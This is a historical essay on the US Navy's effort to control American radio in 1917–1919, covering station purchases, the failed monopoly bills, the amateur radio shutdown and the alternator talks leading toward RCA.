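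In early April 1918, C. W. Waller, Federal's New York sales representative, introduced Lieutenant Commander George Sweet to a lawyer for British Marconi. Sweet had been the Navy's liaison officer with Federal and now supervised its new high-power stations. According to Sweet's later account, the lawyer said he was about to buy the rights to all of Federal's patents and mentioned a price of $1.6 million. Sweet hurried to Washington and urged Roosevelt and Daniels to offer at least as much. Daniels had a draft contract by April 16, and the parties signed on May 15.

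The news can hardly have been as sudden as Sweet made it sound. San Francisco newspapers had been reporting a deal between Federal and Marconi since December, when a banker named Washington Dodge became Federal's president. Howeth refers to British Marconi's "purported effort" to get the patents. He also quotes an earlier historian, Gleason Archer, who could not tell whether someone had fed the Navy rumors to bring about a sale but thought the rumors probably had some basis.

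The Navy paid $1.6 million for eight stations, the American rights to the Poulsen arc, and the improvements by Leonard Fuller, the engineer who had raised the arc's power well beyond 30 kilowatts. Federal continued to manufacture, and FoundSF reports that war orders had increased its workforce from around 30 before 1916 to 300. But it could no longer sell its patents to Marconi, and it needed the navy secretary's permission to sell transmitters for use in the United States. It kept the right to supply the South American venture, in which the Marconi companies held three-quarters of the shares.

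The Navy could already use Federal's patents and was operating the company's stations. Hooper later called the purchase "the first step to forestall the British control of the continuous wave." But he was at sea at the time, and according to Howeth, his stand-in, Lieutenant Commander LeClair, had the narrower aim of making sure the Navy could keep using arcs. Daniels readily approved the purchase because it brought a government monopoly closer.

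The purchase was a weak way to keep continuous waves from Marconi. The basic British patent on the Poulsen arc had expired in 1914. Cyril Elwell, who had brought the arc to America, had been working in Europe since 1913 and had built a 100-kilowatt transmitter for the British navy and a station in Rome that could reach the United States. Marconi could have hired him. Fuller's improvements would have saved the company some time, but probably not much, and the alternator offered another way to produce continuous waves.

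### The missing $600,000

In January 1919 two California bankers sued Dodge. They represented local stockholders and a group of eastern investors that included Coleman du Pont and the bank Lazard Frères, who had bought shares in Federal's parent company from Dodge while he was selling out. The suit alleged that he had valued the shares at $12 when he knew they were worth no more than $3.

At a board meeting on January 17, it came out that only about $1 million of the Navy's $1.6 million had reached Federal's treasury. The directors had voted to pay the Valencia Improvement Company a $480,000 commission for arranging the sale, and at least some of them had not known that Dodge controlled the company. His partners were his brother-in-law and two other men, William Loucks and Waller, the salesman who had introduced Sweet to Marconi's lawyer.

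Dodge did not dispute these facts but denied that the transaction was a fraud. Hiram Johnson Jr., a senator's son who led the attack on him, charged that the Navy deal was already done when the board voted to reward Valencia for bringing it about. Dodge resigned, along with all but two of the directors. He shot himself that June and died nine days later.

The press reports suggest that there were real negotiations, and none of this proves that British Marconi's offer was invented. But the man who brought the Navy the alarming news stood to gain if the Navy acted on it. The Navy tried to recover some of the missing money but failed, and nobody was charged.

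Two years later the Navy gave the patents back. Federal's new president, R. P. Schwerin, had won a $13 million contract to build stations in China, and the Chinese government wanted proof that Federal owned the patents on the equipment. Schwerin maintained that the 1918 contract had only licensed them to the Navy. This was plainly wrong, since Federal had agreed to "grant, bargain, sell, set over, transfer and assign" the patents. The Navy nevertheless signed a new contract on March 19, 1921, returning them for nothing and keeping only a nonexclusive license.

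The Navy most likely agreed because it no longer needed the patents. RCA had absorbed American Marconi, so there was nobody left to keep them from, and the State Department wanted the China project to succeed. Haraden Pratt, who had been Federal's acting chief engineer, gave a different explanation in a 1963 letter. He wrote that Schwerin had run the Republican campaign fund on the Pacific Coast in return for a promise that he could name the next secretary of the navy. The new secretary had been in office only a few weeks when the Navy signed. But Pratt was writing more than 40 years later, and the Navy had reason enough to agree without a bargain.

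### Buying Marconi's ship sets and coastal stations

American Marconi leased its radio sets to shipowners. During the war, the US Shipping Board, a federal agency that built, bought and requisitioned merchant vessels, was becoming the biggest shipowner. To take business from American Marconi, Hooper persuaded the board to let the Navy supply and operate the radios on its new ships.

The stated purpose was to keep the board's orders from competing with military ones. Howeth says the real purpose was to weaken American Marconi and help Daniels move toward a government monopoly. George Clark, a civilian radio expert with the Navy, thought Hooper mainly wanted to protect the military orders but also had a deeper wish to break Marconi's hold.

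When Hooper returned from sea duty in August 1918, he pressed the board to buy the leased sets aboard its other ships. The board soon told the Navy to buy the sets on 267 vessels at the board's expense. The Railroad Administration, which was running the railroads' ships for the government, did the same for 63 more.

American Marconi would not sell the ship sets unless the Navy also bought its coastal stations. The demand made commercial sense, because the Navy would now control the radios on most of the ships those stations served. Daniels readily agreed, and the sale went through on November 30, 1918. The Navy paid $1.45 million for the coastal stations. If the Herald's total of 53 purchased stations is right, and eight of them were Federal's, Marconi sold 45. It kept four high-power stations, in New Jersey, Massachusetts, California and Hawaii.

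The purchase came 19 days after the Armistice, which made it hard to defend as a war measure. It also did not stop American Marconi from building new coastal stations and leasing out new ship sets once Wilson's wartime powers ran out. Only Congress could prevent that, and some of its members were furious that Daniels had bought the stations without asking them. They threatened to impeach him over the Marconi purchase, but the Federal purchase, from which some $600,000 had disappeared, caused him no political trouble.

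## The failed bills for a permanent Navy monopoly, 1916–1919

In December 1916, before the United States entered the war, Daniels had first asked Congress to end private ownership of commercial stations. The House Committee on the Merchant Marine and Fisheries held hearings on two bills, H.R. 19350 in January 1917 and H.R. 13159 in December 1918, but sent neither to the House floor.

Daniels had an ally in the cabinet, Postmaster General Albert Burleson, who wanted the government to run the telephone and telegraph as well as the mails, as most major countries did. According to *Documents in American Telecommunications Policy* (Kittross, 1977), Burleson proposed this to Congress in 1914, and Congress rejected it. Decades before radio, in 1844, Samuel Morse had written that he would prefer the government to own his telegraph, but Congress left it to private companies.

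### The draft of November 1916

On November 21, 1916, the Department of Commerce brought the wireless companies and the interested government departments together to discuss an interdepartmental committee's draft law, whose main sections Howeth summarizes. The draft would have let the Navy compete with the companies for paying customers and put the companies under much tighter rules, but it would not have created a monopoly.

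Section 5 opened government stations to general public business and let the Secretary of Commerce fix the companies' rates. Section 6 let the Navy buy any coastal station whose owner wanted to sell, at a reasonable valuation. Sections 7 and 8 let the Secretary refuse a license to a new station he thought would seriously interfere with an existing one, and decide before a station was built whether its apparatus would qualify. Section 9 let the President close or take over stations whenever he saw fit, whereas the 1912 Act allowed this only in war, public peril or disaster.

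Other sections of the draft restricted use of the airwaves. Section 20 barred commercial stations from frequencies between 75 and 1,500 kilohertz (wavelengths of 200 to 4,000 meters), and Section 21 restricted the number of frequencies for commercial traffic between ship and shore. Section 23 limited the number of shore stations and stopped existing ones from changing their equipment. Section 17 let the Secretary set the maximum decrement, a measure of how quickly each burst from a spark transmitter fades. The 1912 Act had fixed that maximum to limit interference.

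Nally, American Marconi's general manager, objected to nearly all of this. He said the Navy could undercut his company because the Secretary would have no power over the Navy's rates. Section 6 did not say who would decide what valuation was reasonable. Under Section 8, one official's opinion could keep a new invention off the air, and Section 17 invited disputes because nobody could work out a station's decrement before building it.

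Several engineers took the same side. Arthur Kennelly of Harvard, the president of the Institute of Radio Engineers, wrote that peacetime regulation could degenerate into confiscation and had held back the state-owned systems of several European countries. Alfred Goldsmith of the College of the City of New York also protested.

The engineers were not entirely independent of the company, though. Representing the institute, David Sarnoff read Kennelly's letter to the meeting and added his own protest. Sarnoff, who would later run RCA, was also a manager at American Marconi. On January 1 the company put him in charge of all its contracts for ship and shore installations, according to Marconi Service News (1917), its staff magazine.

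Joshua Alexander, the Missouri Democrat who chaired the committee, introduced the draft as H.R. 19350, almost unchanged despite the objections. The bill included a limit on foreign shareholders.

### Interference and duplication

Daniels thought the bill too weak. In a letter of December 26, quoted in the Marconi magazine, he was candid about the bill's purpose. Opening the Navy's stations to commercial business, he wrote, "discourages the extension of any existing commercial systems or the organization of new systems." He asked the committee to go further and have the Navy buy every commercial station on land within two years, including the high-power ones. After that, no private owner could get a license to operate a commercial station on land. Merchant ships would keep their own sets.

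His main argument was that stations interfered with one another. One station had to wait for another to finish, and operators wasted more time quarreling over the air. When a ship was in distress, too many stations joined in, some to help and some only to get news, which caused dangerous confusion.

All this was true, but it did not follow that the government had to own the stations. Aitken compares the radio spectrum to a common pasture, which nobody can use up but too many users can ruin. Governments usually deal with such overcrowding by allocating frequencies. H.R. 19350 already did that, and the extracts from Daniels's letter do not explain why allocation would fail. A single owner could have ended the quarrels between operators, but two spark stations on neighboring wavelengths would still have interfered with each other.

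Nally's answer was no better. He complained that the drafters were trying to solve the problem by limiting stations and frequencies instead of researching its causes. But it was already well known that one cause was noisy spark transmitters, which American Marconi depended on.

Daniels also objected to needless duplication, since the Navy and American Marconi both had chains of coastal stations. Nally admitted that his company's stations did not make money by themselves, but he compared them to telephone exchanges, which earn nothing separately but are necessary for telephone service. Shipowners who leased a set were paying partly for the stations.

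Griggs, the company's president, gave the committee more detail, which appears in the next month's issue of Marconi Service News (1917). About 500 ships on the Atlantic coast leased the company's sets. They could get spare parts, repairs or a replacement for a sick operator at its stations. Griggs doubted the Navy would provide any of this.

These were good reasons for American Marconi to want its own stations, but they did not show that the public needed two chains. Still, Nally evidently meant it when he said the ship sets and the stations were one business, since in 1918 the company refused to sell the sets without the stations.

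Daniels seems to have regarded radio as what economists call a natural monopoly, a business that one operator can run better than several. After the bills failed, his last annual report, for fiscal year 1920, still recommended that the government either take exclusive control of radio or make it a private monopoly. The case for a monopoly was strongest for spark transmitters, because each station took up so much of the spectrum. It weakened as continuous-wave transmitters made room for more stations.

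### Security

Daniels told the committee that stations had to be in government hands "before the first hint of possible hostilities," so the power to take them over in wartime was not enough. In the statement to Congress that he drafted in March 1917, he added that private stations had been "a serious menace to our neutrality" for two and a half years.

He could point to Siasconset, which had forwarded the *Suffolk*'s message without asking the censor, and to the suspicions about Sayville. But the Navy had dealt with both stations under existing law. Nally said the government had used every available method of control, from censorship to seizure, and that nobody was complaining of a lack of authority.

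This was a bold argument for his company to make. In 1914 Griggs had insisted that no law allowed the Navy to censor American Marconi's messages, and the court that dismissed the company's suit had not settled the question. Section 9, which the company opposed, would have settled it in the government's favor. Griggs now proposed instead that Congress let the government take over the stations in an emergency and swear the employees into its service.

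The Navy needed only the 1912 Act to take over the stations that April, which supported the company's side of this argument.

Both men also appealed to foreign practice. Daniels wrote that radio was a strict government monopoly in most foreign countries and close to one in many of the others. Nally replied that Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Canada all left the development of radio to companies, and even subsidized them. But his British and German examples were mostly factories, such as Marconi's at Chelmsford and those of Siemens, which Daniels was not proposing to nationalize. Only the Canadian example, where a Marconi company ran the coastal stations with a government subsidy, directly answered Daniels's claim.

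In January 1917, Nally asked how the Navy could handle overseas traffic from American Marconi's New Jersey stations when British Marconi owned the stations at the other end. The question was odd because the Navy had by then been exchanging messages with a German company's station at Eilvese for more than two years.

### The Navy as competitor

The company had a stronger argument when it complained that the government would be both its competitor and its regulator. The Navy would compete and the Department of Commerce would regulate, but the two had worked on the draft together. The draft gave the Secretary of Commerce power over the companies' rates, licenses and equipment while letting the Navy charge what it liked.

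Griggs told the committee that two of the Navy's witnesses, Commander Todd and Captain Bullard, had admitted that the aim was to make American Marconi give up its coastal stations. By his account, the Navy would take so much of the company's business that it would be glad to sell within five years. Griggs was not neutral, but Daniels had said much the same thing in his letter.

H.R. 19350 itself would not have forced anyone to sell, but it would have made refusing expensive. Daniels's amendment was much closer to the confiscation Kennelly feared, because a station that could not get a license after two years would have been worth little more than scrap. An owner facing that deadline could not have bargained for much, and the bill named nobody to set a fair price.

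Nally claimed that investors had put $40 million into commercial radio in the United States. Even if they had, that figure is a poor guide to what a Navy buyout would have cost, since the Navy paid only $1.45 million for American Marconi's coastal stations in 1918.

The other main objection was that a monopoly would stifle invention. Nally asked whether the United States would have the most developed telephone system in the world if the Navy had been running it from the start. The comparison is partly persuasive, since private firms had developed the arc, the alternator and the triode. But American Marconi was a poor example of private enterprise encouraging invention, because its parent company had left its rights to the Poulsen arc unused while the Navy was putting arcs into service.

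The more serious danger was probably that inventors would have only one customer for shore equipment. If the Navy disliked a new device, nobody else could try it. Daniels may have seen the problem himself, because his March 1917 statement would have left private companies the stations they needed "for the development of the art of radiotelegraphy." His December letter had made no such exception.

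### The first bill dies and a second replaces it

The hearings on H.R. 19350 ran from January 11 to 26, according to the House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries' *Radio communications* (1917). Howeth writes that the United States broke off relations with Germany before the hearings ended, but the break came on February 3, after the last session. The government was now busy with other matters. The committee never reported the bill, and it died when that Congress ended in March.

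H.R. 13159, the subject of the hearings of December 1918, was a new bill that went further than the earlier one, though Howeth describes the hearings as a revival of the same bill. According to *Radio Control By Government Urged in Bill*, a newspaper report of November 25, 1918, the government would buy and operate all shore stations used for commercial purposes. Daniels had asked for essentially the same thing two years earlier.

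Navy officials now argued that a practical monopoly was necessary to carry out international agreements and to keep other stations from interfering with messages to the fleet. The argument about agreements was weak, because the government had been able to enforce international rules through its licenses since 1912, and private companies' stations were already required to accept messages from any maker's set.

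Five days after that report, the Navy bought American Marconi's coastal stations. By the time the hearings opened on December 12, Daniels had largely completed the purchase that the committee was considering whether to authorize. He described the system the Navy had built during the war, praised its foresight in buying the Federal and Marconi stations, and asked Congress to make its control permanent.

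The Navy's war record was new evidence in his favor, but it came from running a military network with no competitors, while merchant ships mostly kept silent. It did not show how well the Navy would serve paying customers in peacetime.

George Edmonds, a Pennsylvania Republican, was furious. He told Daniels that after the committee refused to bring out a bill to buy wireless apparatus, Daniels had "utilized the government's money" to buy it anyway and had taken over the industry "without the consent of Congress."

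Edmonds overstated his case in two ways. In 1917 the committee had let the bill lapse without a decision, which was not quite a refusal. And Congress had consented to the wartime takeover, because the 1912 Act provided for it. But he was right that Daniels had asked Congress for authority to buy the stations, had not received it, and had bought most of them anyway. The threats to impeach Daniels came to nothing, and he stayed in office until the administration ended in March 1921.

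The hearings took five days and ended on December 19. According to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*, a press report on the last session, private companies, equipment manufacturers and a radio club testified against the bill that day, and the only witness in favor was Frederick Phelan, a student of "electro-physics" from New Jersey. Phelan thought government ownership would stimulate invention and treat inventors more fairly. Fessenden's experience was some evidence against the second claim, since the Navy had bought copies of his patented receiver from de Forest's company.

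### Why the committee gave up

On January 16, 1919, the committee voted unanimously to table the bill, which meant setting it aside indefinitely. Nobody revived it.

Howeth attributes much of the bill's defeat to the elections of November 1918, in which the Republicans won both houses of Congress. With the advocates of private industry in control, he writes, government ownership was little short of utopian. But the new Congress did not take office until March. The old committee, with Alexander still in the chair, tabled the bill, and its vote was unanimous, so it did not split along party lines. The elections probably mattered indirectly. Supporters had only a few weeks to get the bill through both houses before they would have to start again with a hostile majority, so Democrats had little reason to fight for it.

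Lobbying certainly played a part, but it does not alone explain why every member of the committee was now willing to drop the bill. American Marconi again led the opposition, and the National Wireless Association organized what Howeth describes as powerful support for it. The amateurs also wrote and testified, and Todd, by now the director of naval communications, offered an amendment that went a long way toward satisfying them. But American Marconi had lobbied just as hard in 1917, with much the same arguments, and the committee had not rejected the bill then.

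The end of the war does more to explain it. Daniels could no longer appeal to an approaching emergency, and Congress was having similar arguments about other industries. The Post Office had taken over the telephone and telegraph during the war. On January 23, a week after the radio vote, the House Committee on the Post Office and Post Roads began the hearings printed as *Government control of the telegraph and telephone systems* (1919). By May 29 the Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce was discussing how to end that control, in *Relinquishment of government control of telephone and telegraph lines* (1919). This suggests that Congress was losing patience with wartime controls generally, although it is not direct evidence of what the radio committee's members thought.

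Daniels's own conduct may have done as much damage as any of these. Members of both parties could resent a cabinet officer for buying an industry before asking Congress for permission. That would help explain why the committee's vote was unanimous, even though its chairman had introduced the earlier bill.

### Daniels's last requests and the return of the stations

After the vote, most Navy officials gave up on a government monopoly and began to support a strong private company under American control, but Daniels did not. On July 11, 1919, Wilson approved the return of the private stations to their owners on March 1, 1920. Daniels wrote to Congress twice within the next two weeks.

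In his letter of July 19, Daniels asked only for a law allowing the Navy's stations to carry commercial messages. He went much further in his letter of July 24, asking for a government monopoly, under the Navy, of both ship-to-shore and transoceanic radio. He also wanted a comprehensive study of radio's problems and a power for the President to reserve bands of wavelengths for particular services.

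In the same letter, Daniels proposed that the Navy help American companies sell radio apparatus and develop stations abroad, and let them use government-owned patents in exchange for patent rights or other payment. This seems inconsistent with the rest of the letter, since he was also asking Congress to exclude private operators at home.

Congress took no action on the second letter, but the first addressed a practical problem. The Navy now owned most of the coastal stations, so returning the rest would not restore a full commercial service for ships. The House Committee on Merchant Marine and Fisheries held a hearing on September 26, recorded in *Authorizing Use of Radio Stations Under Control of Navy Department* (1919), and two more in October.

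The Navy gave up the private stations on March 1, 1920, as planned. American Marconi's high-power stations went to RCA, which had by then taken over the company's business. On June 5 Congress allowed naval stations to carry private commercial messages for two years in places without adequate commercial facilities. It extended the permission in 1922 and 1925 and made it permanent in the Radio Act of 1927.

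## The amateurs and the Navy, 1917–1919

The amateurs quarreled with the Navy because the 1918 bill, as first written, would have ended their hobby. Unlike American Marconi, they had no customers to lose and no stations the Navy wanted to buy.

Most amateurs were boys and young men, and more than 6,000 held licenses by 1917, according to Electronics Notes' *Ham Radio Operation During & After First World War*. Gernsback, who sold radio parts to amateurs and published magazines for them, put their number at over 300,000 in *Amateur Radio Restored* (1919). Part of the gap may be people who only listened, which didn't require a license. But he had already claimed 400,000 in a 1912 letter to the *New York Times*, which would mean the hobby had shrunk during years when it was plainly growing.

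The amateurs had several national organizations, which did not get along. The inventor Hiram Percy Maxim started the American Radio Relay League (ARRL) in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1914 to pass messages across the country from one amateur station to the next. It had about 3,000 members when the war came. Gernsback's Radio League of America was free to join and claimed 21,309 members in 1919. The National Amateur Wireless Association was an offshoot of American Marconi's magazine, with Guglielmo Marconi as its nominal president. Daniels sent it a letter of endorsement anyway, in January 1916. In February 1917 Maxim's magazine, QST, warned readers that relaying messages for rival organizations could lead to every amateur losing his license, a warning White finds dubious.

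### The shutdown

*Amateur Radio Shut Down, 1917* (2017) reprints the order that licensed amateurs received in April 1917. Each amateur had to stop transmitting and receiving at once, lower his antenna to the ground, disconnect his apparatus and make it unusable. He then had to return a form confirming this or face a "rigid investigation." The order was on Department of Commerce paper, but a Navy lieutenant signed it.

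Maxim's League had hoped that amateurs could keep their receivers and listen for illegal transmissions. White notes that people questioned whether the government could lawfully ban listening. They had reason to, because the Radio Act of 1912 required licenses only for transmitting, and the President's power to close stations was a condition of those licenses. Listeners had no license. The order cited the President's other powers as well as the Act, perhaps for this reason.

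*Shut Down and Called Up*, a history of the amateurs' first months off the air, describes uneven enforcement. The Buffalo sheriff and police had closed more than 300 stations by mid-April. In Baltimore, the radio club joined the "sealing parties," which had closed more than 235 by the summer. The club claimed that nobody had yet closed any stations in Washington and that some in Philadelphia were still operating. The Buffalo and Baltimore totals together equal almost a tenth of the country's amateur licenses, so they probably include many sets that could only receive.

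Some amateurs looked for loopholes. In July, QST suggested that readers try using a phantom antenna, which absorbs a transmitter's power instead of radiating it, so that they could test transmitters without sending a signal. Lieutenant Commander Reed Fawell of the Navy replied that "all the experiments usually performed by amateurs must cease," and the magazine withheld an article on the subject. Its editor complained that all amateurs could still do was "read radio books and think radio thoughts."

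Others disobeyed. Radio Amateur News (1919) describes young men who used chicken netting, insulated fences and wire disguised as clotheslines for antennas, some just to see whether the government could find them. Innocent people also came under suspicion. In Philadelphia, police and Secret Service officers questioned James Nassau after a neighbor reported strange noises from his house. The noises came from a key and buzzer that he and his friends were using to practice Morse code. He had packed his radio away in boxes.

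### Operators for the Navy

The Navy badly needed these same amateurs, who already knew Morse code. It had just under 1,000 radiomen at the start of the war and nearly 7,000 by the end. It asked Maxim to help recruit receiving operators for coastal stations and asked the League's members to sell it their idle equipment.

In July 1917 the League began a drive to enlist 2,000 operators. The Navy's publicity bureau wrote an article for QST, which also printed an enrollment form for readers to cut out. Pay ran from $32.50 a month for a beginner to $72 for a chief electrician. Harvard gave the Navy a building for a radio school, and others opened at Columbia University, the Brooklyn Navy Yard and Mare Island in California.

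Nearly 4,000 amateurs eventually served. That would be about two-thirds of the license holders, though some of the recruits may only have been listeners. The drive's success helped to close the magazine QST, which stopped publishing after its September 1917 issue because its readers had joined the services and the shutdown had driven away its advertisers.

Irving Vermilya, a well-known early amateur, did not enjoy his two years in the Navy. According to White, he reviewed them for QST in December 1919 under the title "S.O.L."

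### The League changes sides

The League had also supported the Navy before Congress. When the House committee held hearings on H.R. 19350 in January 1917, every other amateur association opposed the bill. According to Howeth, Maxim's League surprised them by supporting it vigorously.

The bill was aimed at commercial stations, so this was less strange than it looked. At least one group on the other side, the National Amateur Wireless Association, had its own reasons, since it could hardly have backed a bill that American Marconi was fighting.

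The League continued to trust the Navy for most of the war. In the spring of 1918 Maxim persuaded the sponsors of another radio bill to exempt amateurs. That summer, at a hearing on yet another bill that exempted amateurs, the League accepted the Navy's assurance that it did not want to kill amateur radio.

The League stopped trusting the Navy when H.R. 13159 appeared after the Armistice. An amendment to the bill added "private or amateur" before "technical and training school stations," so the original clause must have provided for schools but not amateurs.

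It was a bad time to organize a protest. Amateurs had been off the air for 19 months, thousands of them were away in uniform, and the League had no magazine. (By the following spring it had $33 in the bank.) So it mailed small blue cards to every licensed amateur, addressed to "any member of the family" in case the amateur was away. Maxim devised and wrote the card himself, according to *American Radio Relay League*, a League tribute to him. Amateurs and their relatives, including the families of some amateurs who had died in the war, then sent letters and telegrams against the bill to Washington.

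Maxim also led a delegation to Washington and testified before the committee. He objected only to the provision that would have eliminated amateurs, not to the Navy owning the commercial stations. American Marconi's Nally testified against the same bill with different aims, and Maxim could have accepted a version that put Nally's company out of business.

### Gernsback's campaign and the Navy's amendment

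Gernsback protested much more loudly. He headlined his January 1919 editorial "Prussianizing the American Ether," according to MDWiki's entry on the cartoon that followed in February. The cartoon showed an amateur station under the new rules, where everything was *verboten*, as in Prussia.

In the February issue of his magazine, Electrical Experimenter (1919), Gernsback wrote that the magazine had mailed about 50,000 letters to people interested in radio and that thousands of them had protested to Washington. He also wrongly claimed that nobody else had attempted a nationwide campaign, although the League had sent out its blue cards. Neither the magazine's account nor the League's includes an independent count of the mail that reached Congress.

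Both men's campaigns had some help from within the Navy. Lieutenant J. S. Cooper of the naval reserve told the committee how useful amateurs had been in the war. Two of the radio operators on the *George Washington*, the ship that took President Wilson to the peace conference, were former amateurs.

By then the Navy had offered Todd's amendment, which satisfied most of the amateurs' demands. Gernsback printed an amendment to the same bill, dated December 11, 1918, under the name of a Senator Watson. The two may be the same text, but neither Howeth nor Gernsback connects them.

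The printed amendment would have let amateurs transmit on wavelengths from 150 to 225 meters, slightly better than the 200-meter limit of 1912. Without a special license, they would have been limited to 500 watts, or 250 watts within 150 miles of a coast or the Great Lakes. The amendment would also have let the government bar anyone under 15 from transmitting, which Gernsback welcomed because he thought younger boys had caused most of the trouble.

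He objected to other parts, including a limit of 250 watts on continuous-wave sets everywhere. He wanted 500. Another clause would have let the government forbid amateurs to send during "definite periods of the night or day." He called it a "joker," because the Navy could use it to ban transmission from five in the afternoon until one in the morning, when most people with jobs or schoolwork would be free to operate.

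He objected most strongly to a clause that let the government require licenses for receivers, with fines of up to $600. Thousands of jewelers set their clocks by the Navy's time signals from Arlington, and he thought few of them would bother to apply. He proposed that sellers report their customers' names to the government instead, as they had during the war.

Gernsback credited his letters with bringing about the amendment, but they had little time to have that effect. He later wrote that his Radio League had alerted its members in December, which would have left at most ten days for the warnings to go out, the protests to reach Washington and somebody to draft new clauses.

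The radio engineer Paul Godley testified against the bill for the Radio Club of America on the last day of the hearings. If Congress passed it anyway, he wanted amateurs to have licenses for both sending and receiving, according to *Witnesses Oppose Radio Control Bill*. He also wanted them to be free to put stations anywhere more than five miles from a naval station. If the report is accurate, Godley was willing to accept the receiver licenses that Gernsback opposed.

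### How much the amateurs decided

The committee tabled the bill in January 1919, and amateurs have long counted this as their victory. Clinton DeSoto, who wrote a history of the hobby in 1936, called it an "extraordinary thing," because no amateurs were on the air at the time. Congress had severely restricted them by law in 1912, when thousands were active. The usual explanation for the different outcome is that by 1918 they had a national organization.

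The comparison leaves out American Marconi. In the *New York Times* in 1912, one of the company's employees, Alfred Goldsmith, compared the amateurs' signals to the noise of careless children banging tin pans. By 1918 the company and the equipment manufacturers were opposing the same bill as the amateurs.

The amendment is probably the best evidence of how much influence the amateurs had. It met most of their objections but did not save the bill, which suggests that their protests were not the main obstacle. Gernsback and Godley still opposed it, but they were now mostly arguing over details such as operating hours and the distance from naval stations.

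The historian Jonathan Reed Winkler also gives the amateurs a supporting role, in a passage from *Nexus* that accompanies a reprint of Gernsback's June editorial. In his account, criticism of Daniels's station purchases came first, and testimony from amateurs and companies then discredited Daniels further.

Still, the League's switch was one of the few changes in the lobbying since 1917. A congressman who voted with American Marconi could look like a friend of a British-controlled monopoly, but if he voted with the amateurs, he was standing up for boys who had just served in the Navy. This must have made the bill easier to drop, even for members who were mainly angry with Daniels or thinking about the election results.

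The amateurs probably forced the Navy to make room for them in its plans. It is much harder to credit them with defeating the monopoly, since their second-largest campaigning organization, after Gernsback's, had not opposed it.

### Back on the air

The bans on receiving and transmitting ended separately. On April 12, 1919, the Navy announced that people could listen again from April 15. (Some histories, including *The Wayback Machine*, say the receiving ban ended on April 12.) A Navy letter that Gernsback printed applied the change to amateurs, schools, jewelers and manufacturers, but not to stations that received commercial traffic. Nobody could transmit until the President proclaimed peace. Amateurs would then need new licenses from the Department of Commerce, because all their old ones had expired.

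Before the war, listeners had mostly picked up Morse code, but now they heard voices too. Gernsback was delighted, but he also told his readers that they had brought some of their troubles on themselves by swearing, quarreling and hogging the airwaves. He suggested that every club appoint members to listen for offenders, and he offered to print the names of those who ignored a warning.

Gernsback expected the ban on transmitting to end within about a month, but it lasted into the fall. Canada let its amateurs back on the air in May. The League drafted an editorial to celebrate a reopening on August 1, but the Navy then announced that it would instead wait for the official declaration of peace. QST pointed out that peace would end the Navy's authority over amateurs anyway.

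At the same time, the Navy was trying to win the amateurs over. In August it announced that its Great Lakes station would send nightly messages for them to practice receiving, to keep them interested and in training. On October 5 a naval station in New York began a similar service, according to United States Early Radio History. Amateurs were a reserve of trained operators, and the Navy had just seen how useful such a reserve was. But for much of this time it forbade them to transmit.

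The League suspected Daniels of keeping amateurs silent until he could get a new radio law through Congress. His letters of July 1919, which asked for a monopoly and did not mention amateurs, make the suspicion plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. Franklin Roosevelt, still the assistant secretary, promised to raise the matter with Daniels. The League asked members to write to their representatives and got a resolution challenging the ban introduced in Congress.

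The Navy then relented. The ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I* dates the amateurs' return to transmitting to November 1919. The United States did not formally end its war with Germany until 1921, so Daniels had dropped his condition. The new licenses required amateurs to read Morse at ten words a minute, twice the prewar speed and the same speed as in the amendment Gernsback had printed. The amateurs were transmitting again about four months before the companies got their stations back.

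## How RCA was negotiated, 1919

While Daniels was asking Congress for a public radio monopoly, the Marconi companies were trying to buy General Electric's Alexanderson alternator. They needed continuous-wave transmitters for their high-power stations, and the alternator was the best one. Navy officers stopped the sale in April 1919 and then had to find General Electric another customer.

### Marconi's offer

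General Electric and the Marconi companies had been discussing the alternator since 1915, when a Marconi engineer admitted to Alexanderson that his company had to get alternators or get out of business. That July, British Marconi agreed to buy alternators only from General Electric. In return, General Electric would sell them only to Marconi, the US government and, for telephony, Western Electric. But the agreement didn't require General Electric to make any alternators or Marconi to buy any. The large alternator was still unproven, and wartime Britain was short of dollars.

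Once the alternator had worked well at New Brunswick, General Electric no longer wanted to promise it to one customer. Italy, France and Sweden were asking about it. The company had also come to distrust Marconi. H. M. Hobart, a General Electric engineer, returned from London in January 1918 after talking to more than a dozen British radio experts. He reported that Marconi bought its competitors and then stopped developing their systems. General Electric therefore wanted a royalty on each station's revenue as well as a price for the machine, partly so that it could complain if Marconi left the alternators idle. Marconi's negotiators refused.

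The talks resumed at the end of February 1919. The Marconi companies offered to buy 24 complete transmitters, 10 for the British company and 14 for the American one, according to Merrill's *Radio Corporation of America (RCA) Origin and the Navy*. Howeth puts the offer at $3,048,000, or $127,000 each. General Electric's letters give a base price of $125,000, which would bring the total to $3 million. General Electric asked for 7.5 percent of each transmitter's gross revenue, and then for 5 percent. Nally offered an extra $1 million instead, and General Electric turned it down.

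Merrill and Howeth both say that Marconi wanted exclusive use of the alternator. General Electric had refused, but an order for 24 alternators would have had much the same effect, because it would have kept the factory busy until 1921.

It is not clear how close they were to a deal. On March 31 E. P. Edwards, who was in charge of General Electric's radio sales, suggested approaching the telegraph companies instead. Alexanderson wrote a few days later that he would rather see Marconi adopt another system than go ahead without royalties.

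But Edwards then drafted a final offer that conceded a good deal. The royalty would start at 1 percent on the first $100,000 of a transmitter's annual revenue and rise to 5 percent on the fifth. Alexanderson expected each alternator to earn at least $300,000 a year. If the rate rose one point at a time, General Electric would have collected $6,000 on that, instead of $15,000 at a flat 5 percent. Nally had meanwhile proposed a very low royalty. The two men might well have compromised, but Edwards never sent the draft.

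### How the Navy found out

Hooper knew about the talks because Edwards was his friend. Hooper had told Edwards that he had a "big proposition" in mind for General Electric and asked him to keep it secret, but Edwards promptly told his superiors.

In mid-February Hooper warned Daniels that a sale was likely. Because Hooper was only a lieutenant commander, he asked for a more senior officer to deal with the companies and suggested Rear Admiral William Bullard, who then commanded American naval forces in the Adriatic. Bullard had been a Navy witness for Daniels's first bill in 1917. On his way home, Bullard stopped in Paris and told Daniels that he could not support a government monopoly. By Howeth's account, he offered to take a different post if the job required him to support one, and Daniels said it did not.

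Hooper did not want the government to run commercial radio either; he wanted an American company to take over Marconi's stations. He later wrote in the magazine Radio Broadcast that it was "obviously impracticable" for the government to operate high-power stations as a business, exchanging messages with commercial stations abroad.

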